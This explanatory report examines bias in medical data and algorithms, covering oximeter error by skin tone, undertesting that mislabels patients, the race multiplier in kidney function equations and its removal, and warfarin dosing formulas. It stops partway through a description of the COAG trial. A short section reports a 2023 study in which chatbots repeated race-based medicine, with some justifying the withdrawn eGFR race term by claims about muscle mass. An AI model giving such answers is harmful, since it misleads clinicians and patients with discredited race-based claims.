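The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter accuracy. In January 2025 it published new recommendations, which its *Pulse Oximeters* page describes as a draft. Its 2013 guidance remains in effect until the draft is final. The FDA describes its recommendations as non-binding, so manufacturers would not have to follow even the final version.

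In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to show that a device performs comparably across skin tones. Healio (2025), a medical news outlet, reports that the FDA recommends assessing skin tone both by eye, for example with the Monk Skin Tone Scale chart, and by calculation from a measurement of skin color. These assessments would improve on much of the research, which relies on recorded race because health records rarely include skin tone. Manufacturers of devices that pass could say so on the label. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to qualify without significant changes, and it intends to review their new labels within 30 days. The recommendations don't cover oximeters for general wellness, sport or aviation.

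At least one manufacturer already reports accuracy across skin tones. In July, Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that the FDA had cleared a sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That figure is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. Squaring removes the sign, so the figure alone does not show whether the sensor still reads high on dark skin. A better sensor also cannot correct readings already in the records that developers use for training.

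### When an untested patient counts as healthy

When a test result is missing rather than wrong, the developer has to decide what the blank means. Common definitions of sepsis rely on a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood, so a patient who never has one counts as free of sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) named the resulting problem in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Developers have a practical reason to label untested patients as healthy, because a model trained without them might apply only to the small share of patients whom doctors had already chosen to test.

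Let T be 1 if a patient is tested and 0 if not. If the test is always right, the recorded label is Y = Y* × T, where Y* is the patient's true condition. Disparate censorship means the testing rate, P(T = 1), differs between groups. Undertesting means doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors test 60% of the ill patients in group A and 48% of those in group B.

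| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and tested, so recorded as ill | 60 | 48 |
| Ill but untested, so recorded as healthy | 40 | 52 |
| True rate of illness | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded rate of illness | 6.0% | 4.8% |

A model that can tell the groups apart wrongly learns that risk is 25% higher in group A. If a patient's group were the model's only input and the hospital set the alert threshold at 5%, the model would flag everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If staff then used the alerts to decide whom to test, group B would get even fewer tests, and the next model would learn from even fewer recorded cases from group B.

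Equal testing rates would not rule this out, because the label's accuracy depends on how many ill people go untested. Suppose doctors also test 240 healthy people in group A and 252 in group B. Each group then gets 300 tests, so there is no disparate censorship, but the recorded cases are still 60 and 48.

Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting makes a model rank patients less well in one group, which matters if staff have time only for those at the top of the list. If the two groups have the same mix of features and the same link between features and illness, no gap appears, because the model cannot distinguish the groups. In the example, it would give everyone a risk of 5.4%, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. If one group is at higher risk, the gap widens as doctors undertest that group, since most of the ill people belong to it. Undertesting the lower-risk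 group had little effect in their simulations, where the difference in AUC stayed at or below 0.01.

The result is more complicated when an illness has different symptoms in two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If a doctor looks for the right symptoms in women but requires them to be more severe before ordering a test, the doctor will miss milder cases, but a model can still learn to rank patients correctly by risk. But if the doctor looks for symptoms typical of men, some high-risk women go untested and the model learns the wrong ranking. All these results concern ranking, and a model that ranks patients correctly can still report risks that are too low.

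### Testing rates in emergency departments

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) examined about 878,000 emergency visits to two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan, to see whether doctors test Black and White patients differently. In Boston, White patients got a complete blood count, a basic test of blood cells, in 69.6% of visits, and Black patients in 60.5%. But the median White patient was nine years older, and triage nurses had rated White patients as somewhat more urgent.

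The researchers therefore matched each visit with one by a patient of the other race who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. The table gives the testing rates in Boston after matching and, for both hospitals, the gap between White and Black patients in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Test | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Gap, Boston | Gap, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
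| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Most of the original gap in blood counts disappeared, and the gap in troponin tests reversed. A model of heart damage might therefore err in the opposite direction from a model of sepsis. The remaining gaps are small, but blood cultures are uncommon, so a gap of 0.9 percentage points means that Black patients got about 8% fewer. The gap in the worked example is much larger, at 20%, but the two are not directly comparable because the study counted tests among all visits, while the example concerns tests among people who are truly ill.

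In Boston, matching kept 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients', so the results describe only the visits that had a counterpart. The triage score could itself be biased, but the results were similar when the researchers matched without it.

### Overtesting and lower need

One objection is that the group with more tests may be getting too many. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, a study of 3.7 million hospital encounters in four US states. They chose patients whose main diagnosis at discharge was a symptom, such as chest pain or fainting. Hospitals are allowed to use such a diagnosis only when they have found nothing more specific, so any scan or stress test these patients had probably did not find the cause.

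Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients' odds of getting a related test were 0.74 times those of White patients, after adjustment for hospital, insurance and neighborhood income. If 35% of White patients got the test, that would mean about 28% of comparable Black patients did. The odds were equal for Hispanic and White patients in the emergency department, and for Black and White patients admitted to the hospital. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that White patients may get more unnecessary tests and that Black patients may have more missed diagnoses, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

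The difference matters for a model. An unnecessary test on a healthy person usually comes back negative, which leaves the person's label the same as it would be without the test. If White patients' extra tests all went to healthy people, the testing gap would waste money but change few labels. Some tests give false positives, though, so heavy overtesting could add false cases to the group tested more. The other group's labels would then be closer to the truth, and a developer who tried to correct them by adding cases would make the model worse.

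The other objection is that Black patients in these studies may have needed fewer tests. In the matched study, age, complaint and triage score account for much of the raw gap, so treating the 9-point difference in blood count testing as bias overstates the bias. What remains could reflect doctors' judgment or differences that the researchers didn't match on, such as other illnesses. Chang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences reflect overtesting or undertesting. A testing gap is a good reason to investigate a label, but it does not measure how wrong the label is.

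### Learning from the patients whom doctors did test

The simplest remedy is to train only on tested patients. This assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk. The assumption fails if the doctor noticed something that isn't in the record, such as how sick a patient looked. The remedy also requires doctors to have tested some patients of every kind. Otherwise, the model's predictions for some patients would be extrapolated from people unlike them.

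Reweighting is meant to make the tested patients resemble all patients. If patients of a certain kind had a 10% chance of being tested, each one who was tested counts ten times. The method relies on the same assumption about unrecorded differences, and it becomes unstable when some patients had almost no chance of being tested, because a few patients then dominate the result. This is common in emergency care, where doctors often follow fairly sharp rules about who gets a test.

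In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) use the untested patients as well. Their method first trains a model on tested patients and estimates everyone's chance of getting a test. It then gives each untested patient a provisional label, which is the model's own estimate of that patient's risk, and retrains the model on the real and provisional labels together. The retraining adds a penalty based on

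P(recorded as ill) = P(ill) × P(tested)

The more likely an untested patient was to get a test, the more the penalty lowers that patient's estimated risk. This offsets some of the undercount in a group that doctors rarely test. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

The method assumes that the recorded features capture everything that affects both testing and illness, and that race affects who gets a test but not who is ill once those features are known. These assumptions are hard to meet because the oximeter misreads oxygen levels, one of the most important features.

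In simulations, the method reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients did better, at 0.815, but fell to 0.623 in the worst simulated case, while the new method never fell below 0.768. Chang and Wiens then tried the method on the records of 5,301 intensive care patients, hiding some of the sepsis labels to imitate biased testing. It scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels. None of these models predicted sepsis very well, and three of the eight alternatives had smaller racial gaps, though one of them was useless at prediction.

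In *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) account for what doctors see but don't record. Their model gives each patient an unrecorded factor, such as visible pain, that raises both the risk of disease and the chance of a test. This is more realistic but leaves too many possibilities, since the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy. They narrow the range with two constraints based on outside knowledge. The first is the overall rate of the disease, if public health research has established it. The second is that at least one feature has no effect on testing among people at equal risk. For example, height probably doesn't affect whether a patient gets a cancer test, once her risk is taken into account.

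In the worked example, knowing that 10% of all patients are ill would show that 92 cases are missing, but not, by itself, that 40 are in group A and 52 in group B. That split would depend on the model's other assumptions. Published disease rates can also be too low if they come from the same unequal testing. Balachandar and colleagues applied their model to breast cancer among 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, whom doctors don't routinely screen. The model's risk estimates predicted later diagnoses, and the testing pattern it inferred matched known public health policy.

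Checking any of these methods requires the true outcomes that are missing from the data. Chang and Wiens could score their sepsis models only because about 90% of the patients in their dataset had received a blood culture. They call for trials of such models in actual use, for example by running a model alongside clinicians. A hospital would also have to test some patients its doctors would normally not test, to learn what its records leave out.

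## The race adjustment in kidney function estimates

Kidney specialists deliberately included race in their standard formula for estimating kidney function, whereas the pulse oximeter's differences by race were unintended. For about two decades, US laboratories reported higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. These estimates went into health records as ordinary laboratory values. A developer who trains a model on those records can delete the race field and still give the model a number that depends on race.

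### What the estimate measures

Kidneys clean the blood by filtering it through tiny units called nephrons. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of plasma, the liquid part of blood, that all the working nephrons filter in a minute. Doctors report it in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size. A GFR below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease, and a GFR below 30 indicates severe disease.

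Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a tracer and taking carefully timed blood and urine samples. This is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually calculate an estimate (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less, but *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) explains that other things change its level too. Muscular people make more creatinine, a high-protein diet can raise it, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without affecting filtration.

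The equations therefore include other facts about the patient. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the equation that many laboratories used from 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The estimate falls as creatinine rises, and it falls by about 0.7% for each year of age. The last term raises it by 15.9% for Black patients only.

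### The evidence for the multiplier

The adjustment first appeared in 1999, in an equation built with data from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control. Researchers used the data to relate creatinine to directly measured GFR, fitting the equation to 1,070 participants and checking it on another 558. At the same measured GFR, age and sex, Black participants had higher creatinine on average, and the widely used version of the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21.

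Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* reports that 197 participants self-identified as Black. According to Mohottige and colleagues, however, study staff assigned that category by skin color. The analysis also counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and "other" participants as White.

To explain the difference in creatinine, the 1999 paper cited earlier research that found greater average muscle mass in Black people. Mohottige and colleagues consider that research weak because it relied on convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle.

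The 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) used data from a broader group of 8,254 people in ten studies, nearly a third of them Black. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants' measured GFR was 15.9% higher on average, so the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. An important source of Black participants was a study of 1,807 African Americans with kidney disease and high blood pressure. That study included nobody with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. The equation took no account of diet or muscle mass, so any effect of poverty on what those participants ate, and therefore on their creatinine, would have been included in the race term.

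The multiplier still has defenders. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* cites a national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% greater among Black than White people, and other studies in which the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, height and weight. It also points out that the multiplier implied higher creatinine in Black people for the same kidney function, not healthier kidneys. The difference in average creatinine appeared in more than one American dataset, but its cause is uncertain, and a group's average muscle mass is a poor guide to an individual patient's.

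The equation also performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If the difference came from something that people of African descent share, it should have appeared in these populations too.

### A patient near the transplant threshold

For a hypothetical 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.57, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 18.0 without the multiplier. With it, the laboratory reports 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9.

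In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Waiting time largely determines a patient's place in line for a kidney from a deceased donor. A White man with the same blood test could start accumulating it now, but this man has to get sicker first. His unadjusted value must fall to about 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is 20. If his kidney function declines by 2 points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 delays his start by about 1.4 years.

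The multiplier could also delay the steps before listing. An unadjusted estimate of 55 becomes 63.7, which is above the cutoff of 60, so a doctor looking at that result alone would see no kidney disease and might not refer the patient to a specialist.

### The equation without race

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in these estimates, and it recommended a race-free equation, which CKD-EPI published in 2021. Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier and given Black patients the value the old equation gave everyone else. The developers of the new equation instead refitted the whole formula to the same data without race, which changed the result for every patient. The man in the example and a White man of the same age and creatinine now both get 19.3. The White man used to get 18.0.

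The developers checked the alternatives against directly measured GFR in 4,050 other people. The table shows the median error in each group and, in the last column, the gap between the two errors, calculated before rounding.

| Equation | Black participants | All other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
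| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

These results show that the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, as its critics said, but also that the race-free creatinine equation is less accurate for everyone else and leaves a wider gap in error between the groups. The new equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function. That can bring earlier diagnosis and earlier listing for a transplant, but it can also label healthy people as ill or keep patients from drugs that doctors avoid when kidney function is low. The equation overestimates other patients' kidney function, so they face the opposite risks, such as late diagnosis.

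Most of these errors are modest, since at least 85% of estimates in each group fell within 30% of the measured value. The check also provides little evidence about errors at the transplant threshold, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

The last row is the most encouraging because adding cystatin C nearly eliminates the error for Black patients without using their race. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, and diet affects it less than it affects creatinine. Measuring it can correct much of the error that the multiplier was supposed to correct, for patients whose clinics order the test.

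Most of this research is American. In Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the old and new equations in 21,617 adults of six ethnic backgrounds. The new equation lowered kidney function estimates for African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants and modestly increased the number identified as having kidney disease, but it changed few people's overall classification.

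### Returning lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required race-neutral estimates for new registrations from mid-2022. That change did not help Black patients already on the list who had joined it late. In December 2022, OPTN's board voted to make hospitals review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had disadvantaged. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, the policy took effect on January 5, 2023.

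By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total, as HealthDay (2026) reported from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The typical wait for a kidney is three to five years, so 1.7 years is a substantial gain. By the end of the study, 7,484 of these candidates had received a transplant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), though some of them would have received one without the extra time.

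To estimate the policy's effect, Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after January 2023 among 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. For all other candidates, the change was 0.6 and not statistically significant. Both rates then declined at the same pace, which suggests the later decline had little to do with the policy. Comparing the two groups helps rule out causes that affected all patients in early 2023, but not another change that helped only Black patients then.

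Extra waiting time doesn't create more kidneys, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down. In an accompanying commentary, L. Ebony Boulware, who co-wrote the 2023 review of these equations, took the results to suggest that the policy had not harmed patients of other races. On average that seems right, but the total number of transplants was growing during the study, which would make small losses hard to detect. White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

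Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any waiting time back. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so they may have had no earlier test to find. Others had been tested, but the transplant hospital had to find the results, sometimes years later and in another health system's files. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and 109 received extra time, ranging from one month to 21 years.

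Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, likewise found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the policy's first year, though the share varied considerably between centers. In Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, Schold notes that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results. The correction therefore depended on records that unequal care had left incomplete, and it probably missed many of the patients who had seen doctors least.

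### Adoption in 2026

OPTN's rules cover transplant listing, and laboratories changed equations at different times. The Department of Veterans Affairs asked all its laboratories to switch by April 2022, and most soon reported that they had, according to the AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Four years later, adoption was still uneven. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) summarizes an October panel of clinicians who had introduced the race-free equation in their health systems. One system reports separate estimates based on creatinine, cystatin C and both combined. Another reports only the creatinine estimate unless a clinician asks for more. Its pharmacy leaders at first resisted the change because they worried about drug doses.

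At Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, nobody opposed the change, but doctors had to tell some people for the first time that they had kidney disease. Cost was the harder problem, because 20% to 30% of patients there pay for their own care, which makes routine cystatin C testing difficult to justify. Some health systems also own bedside analyzers that still calculate eGFR with an older equation and are hard to update.

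Drug dosing often relies on a different formula, Cockcroft-Gault, which dates from 1976 and has no race term. Its developers used data from 249 men. In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for replacing it with the 2021 equation. Until that happens, one patient can have two different kidney estimates on the same day, one in the laboratory results and another used to set the drug dose.

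### Old values in a new dataset

Training data for health care AI often covers many years, so it can contain eGFR values from both equations. For the 55-year-old with a creatinine of 3.57, the record would show these values:

| Equation in use | If he is Black | If he is White |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

If the laboratory switches equations between two visits and kidney function stays the same, a Black man's eGFR falls by 1.6 points and a White man's rises by 1.3. Many models of kidney disease use the trend in eGFR as a feature, and they would treat the switch as a decline in one patient and a recovery in the other. The error is harder to spot in data pooled from several hospitals, because each switched on a different date.

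The switch can reverse which group seems to have more kidney disease. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* applied both equations to the same national survey from 2017 and 2018. Under the old equation, 6.8% of Black adults and 8.5% of White adults had a low eGFR. Under the new one, the figures were 9.7% and 6.4%. The blood samples were identical, so models trained on the old and new values would learn opposite associations between race and kidney disease.

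A model can still infer a patient's recorded race when race is left out of its features. Suppose it receives creatinine, age, sex and an eGFR from the 2009 equation. The first three determine the unadjusted estimate. If the stored eGFR is 15.9% higher, the laboratory had recorded the patient as Black. A flexible model can learn to use that difference without anyone intending it to.

If the records include creatinine, developers building a training set can recalculate every eGFR value with a single equation. In *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024) used creatinine results stored between 2016 and 2019 to calculate eGFR with both equations for about 1.5 million adults in the US military health system.

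The labels are harder to repair. Recalculating a value from 2015 does not add the diagnosis, referral, or earlier waiting list date that would have followed if the laboratory had reported a lower number. A model trained to predict recorded kidney disease would still learn that Black patients are diagnosed later. A developer can partly get around this by defining kidney disease from recalculated test results instead of diagnosis codes, but this only works for patients who had the tests.

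### Race-based formulas in chatbots

The multiplier also remains in the text that language models learn from. Textbooks, guidelines, lecture notes and web calculators repeated the old equation for two decades, usually with the explanation about muscle mass. A passage from 2012 has no warning that specialists later abandoned its formula.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested whether chatbots repeated race-based medicine. They asked nine questions, five times each, of four chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The questions covered kidney function, lung capacity and old false beliefs about race, such as differences in skin thickness. Every chatbot repeated race-based medicine in at least some answers. When asked how to calculate eGFR, both versions of ChatGPT included race and justified this with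 claims about Black people's muscle mass. Answers to the same question also varied between attempts, so a single correct answer was weak evidence that a chatbot would get it right again.

Those systems are outdated, and their results should not be used to judge current models, which are far more capable and have had years of text about the 2021 equation available for training. A hospital that plans to use a chatbot can still apply the study's method by asking it for an eGFR many times, with and without a stated race, and checking each answer against the 2021 equation. Passing would show that the model can apply the formula, which is much easier than recommending equal treatment.

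Marking the answers takes some care because many tools still use race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) cites a March 2025 count that found medical guidance still used race or ethnicity for 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, and a handful of devices and laboratory tests. One common lung function test uses a lower expected lung capacity for Black patients, so damaged lungs can look normal. A chatbot that includes race when describing such a tool may be reporting current practice correctly. Its answer is wrong if it presents the adjustment as a biological fact or recommends a formula that specialists have withdrawn.

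### Arguments over race in clinical formulas

According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. For example, a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean has had a race-free version since 2021. But many physicians and hospital systems want to keep race in at least some formulas.

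David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told The Markup that the designers of many such tools meant well by Black patients and saw the adjustments as progressive, but didn't check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice. The kidney equation fits this description. Its developers included Black participants, whereas the earlier formula had barely considered race, and they improved average accuracy. They then left doctors to apply fixed cutoffs to the results in the United States, where Black people are more than three times as likely as White people to develop kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant.

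The main argument for keeping race is accuracy. Andrew Levey, who led the work on the 1999 equation and later helped build the race-free one, argued with coauthors in 2020 for a cautious approach that would keep the estimates accurate without putting any racial group at a disadvantage. According to the medical news site MDedge, their proposals included telling patients that the calculation uses race, accommodating those who decline to identify themselves by race, and using cystatin C more. The accuracy table gives this position some support, since deleting the multiplier without other changes doubled the size of the error for Black patients.

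A stronger argument for including race is based on data quality rather than biology. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied the prediction of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Models like these usually include family history, but the health system documents it less reliably for Black patients. Their relatives may also have had cancer that was never diagnosed. In the study, a reported family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for White participants.

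Suppose, for example, that 20% of people in each group have a family history of the disease, and that it raises their risk from 2% to 4%. The records include every such history for White patients but only half of them for Black patients. White patients with no recorded history then have a risk of 2%. Among Black patients with no recorded history, one in nine has one, so their average risk is about 2.2%. A race-blind model gives both groups the same intermediate figure, which is too low for the Black patients. A model that includes race can learn that the risk for patients with no recorded history differs between the groups.

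Zink and colleagues found that their race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. Including race had a similar benefit in the diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested. The kidney multiplier, by contrast, delayed Black patients' care.

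Race is a crude stand-in for the quality of a record, because a race adjustment applies the same correction to a Black patient whose family history is complete as to one whose history is blank. The correction also goes out of date as records improve. Asking all patients more carefully about their family history would address the incomplete records directly, just as measuring cystatin C addresses the weakness of creatinine. But collecting better data takes time and money, and a hospital that must choose a model today may find the adjusted one safer for the patients it is meant to protect.

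Some researchers would replace race with genetic ancestry. Mohottige and colleagues are wary of this because many ancestry studies sort people into categories, such as "African" and "European", that closely resemble those in the census, without identifying the genes that raise kidney risk.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. A race term is easier to defend when developers can test it against the true outcome, know which flaw in the data it corrects, and have worked out who gains and who loses at the cutoff doctors will use. The kidney multiplier met only the first of these conditions. Hospitals that buy models can now consult the published criteria in Runquist for keeping race or ancestry as a variable.

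### The federal rule on decision support tools

US law addresses these formulas most directly in 45 CFR 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services issued this regulation in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The regulation applies to "patient care decision support tools", which include any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions, such as a neural network or a printed eGFR chart.

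As issued, the rule bars hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to find out which of their tools use variables that measure any of those traits, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two requirements in May 2025.

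The rule does not forbid using race as a variable or ban any specific formula. A hospital could keep a cancer model like the one Zink and colleagues tested, provided it had examined the risk. The rule applies to organizations that use a tool, so a software company that receives no federal health funds has no direct obligation under it.

The rule's largest gap is that the duty to search covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. The care-management score that predicted spending had no race variable, so a hospital could complete the search without examining the score closely, even though the ban on discrimination would still apply. A model that uses old eGFR values is a borderline case, because race was used to calculate those values but is not listed among the model's inputs.

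A separate federal rule from 2024 required makers of certified EHR software to let users see how a predictive tool was developed, including whether it uses race. In late 2025 the department proposed to drop much of that requirement as part of a wider deregulation. Earlier that year, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that unintentionally harm one group. Most distortions in health data involve this kind of unintentional harm.

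Federal requirements were still narrowing in late November 2026, according to Runquist, so the 2024 duties may no longer apply in full and a hospital should check the current text of 92.210. OPTN's policy, by contrast, covered a single formula, specified which patients hospitals had to look for, and required documents for each correction. Within three years, researchers could count the transplants that followed.

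## Who enrolls in trials: the warfarin dosing algorithm

Dosing formulas for warfarin, a widely used blood thinner, are an unusually well-tested example of selection bias, in which the people studied differ from those an algorithm will serve. Several of these formulas predict a patient's dose partly from genes. Their developers used data mostly from White and Asian patients and left out gene variants that matter mainly in people of African ancestry. A randomized trial later tested such formulas in Black and other patients, so the effect on dosing is known.

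Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, for example in people with an irregular heartbeat or a mechanical heart valve. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much causes bleeding. To find the right dose, doctors track the international normalized ratio (INR), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. A healthy person's INR is about 1, and most patients on warfarin aim for 2 to 3. *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (Johnson, Caudle and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 1 to 20 milligrams for the daily dose needed to reach the target INR. Finding a patient's dose by trial and error can take months.

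Dosing mistakes are common and serious. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022) cites an estimate that warfarin accounted for a third of older Americans' emergency hospitalizations for drug side effects between 2007 and 2009. Doctors now have newer alternatives, but *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* still lists warfarin as the best choice for people with mechanical heart valves or severe kidney problems. Warfarin is also the cheapest oral blood thinner, so poorer patients are likely to depend on it more.

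### How the formulas set a dose

Two genes explain much of the variation in the warfarin dose people need. VKORC1 encodes the protein that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9 encodes a liver enzyme that breaks the drug down. People who make less of the protein, or whose enzyme works slowly, need less warfarin. The CYP2C9 variants numbered 2 and 3 are the common slow versions in people of European ancestry, while variants 5, 6, 8 and 11 occur mainly in people of African ancestry.

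*Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008) presented a formula based on 1,015 participants. Each copy of variant 3 lowered the predicted dose by 33%, each copy of variant 2 by 19%, and each copy of a common VKORC1 variant by 28%. A year later, the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) published another formula in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), using data from 4,043 patients. CPIC (2016) prints its coefficients in a supplement to the dosing guideline. Leaving out the terms for interacting drugs and for other racial categories, it is:

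√(weekly dose in mg) = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × age in decades + 0.0087 × height in cm + 0.0128 × weight in kg − genetic terms − 0.2760 if the patient is Black

The genetic terms cover VKORC1 and variants 2 and 3 of CYP2C9. One copy of variant 3, for instance, subtracts 0.9357. These terms subtract nothing for a patient with none of the tested variants.

A hypothetical Black man of 60 is 175 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and carries one copy of variant 8. The laboratory tests only for variants 2 and 3, so his result looks normal and the formula treats variant 8 as absent. The right side of the formula comes to 6.31, which gives 39.8 mg a week, or 5.7 mg a day. In a draft of the CPIC guideline, Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) advised lowering the calculated dose by 15% to 30% for each copy of a variant like his. That would be 4.0 to 4.8 mg a day, so the unadjusted formula gives him 18% to 43% more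 than the draft recommends.

This problem could affect many patients. According to Medical Genetics Summaries' *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*, 45% to 50% of people who report African ancestry carry variant 5, 6, 8 or 11, or rs12777823, a nearby genetic marker also associated with lower doses in African Americans. The variants the formulas do include are rare in this group. In one international genetic dataset, variant 2 makes up 12% of the copies of the gene in people of European ancestry and 1% in people of African ancestry. For variant 3, the figures are 7% and nearly zero.

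### Whose data the developers had

A later analysis of the consortium's data (Gage, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2010) included 3,113 White, 1,103 Asian and 670 Black participants from 11 countries. Black people made up about 14% of the total, close to their share of the US population. Proportional enrollment did not protect them, because the formula could not account for variants that nobody had measured. Even with the right test, 670 people is a small sample for estimating the effects of rare variants, because a variant that makes up 1% of the copies of a gene would appear only about 13 times.

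The wider field has the same weakness. *Warfarin dosing algorithms* (Asiimwe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 433 formulas and counted a group as included if it made up at least 5% of the participants. By that standard, 49% of the formulas included Asian people, 43% included White people and 28% included Black people. Black people typically made up 14% of the data in the formulas that included them, compared with 90% for White people. Developers in African countries other than Egypt produced only two of the 433 formulas.

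Of the dosing formulas that included Black people and used genetic data, only 36% covered any CYP2C9 variant besides 2 and 3. Formulas built entirely on Black patients explained a median of 34% of the variation in dose, compared with 51% for those built entirely on White patients. This gap is due partly to which variants researchers measured and partly to how little they know about the causes of dose differences in Black patients.

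### The COAG trial

*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of whether genetic information improved dosing. The trial, Clarification of Optimal Anticoagulation through Genetics (COAG), enrolled 1,015 adults starting warfarin at 18 US centers between 2009 and 2013, of whom 275 were Black.

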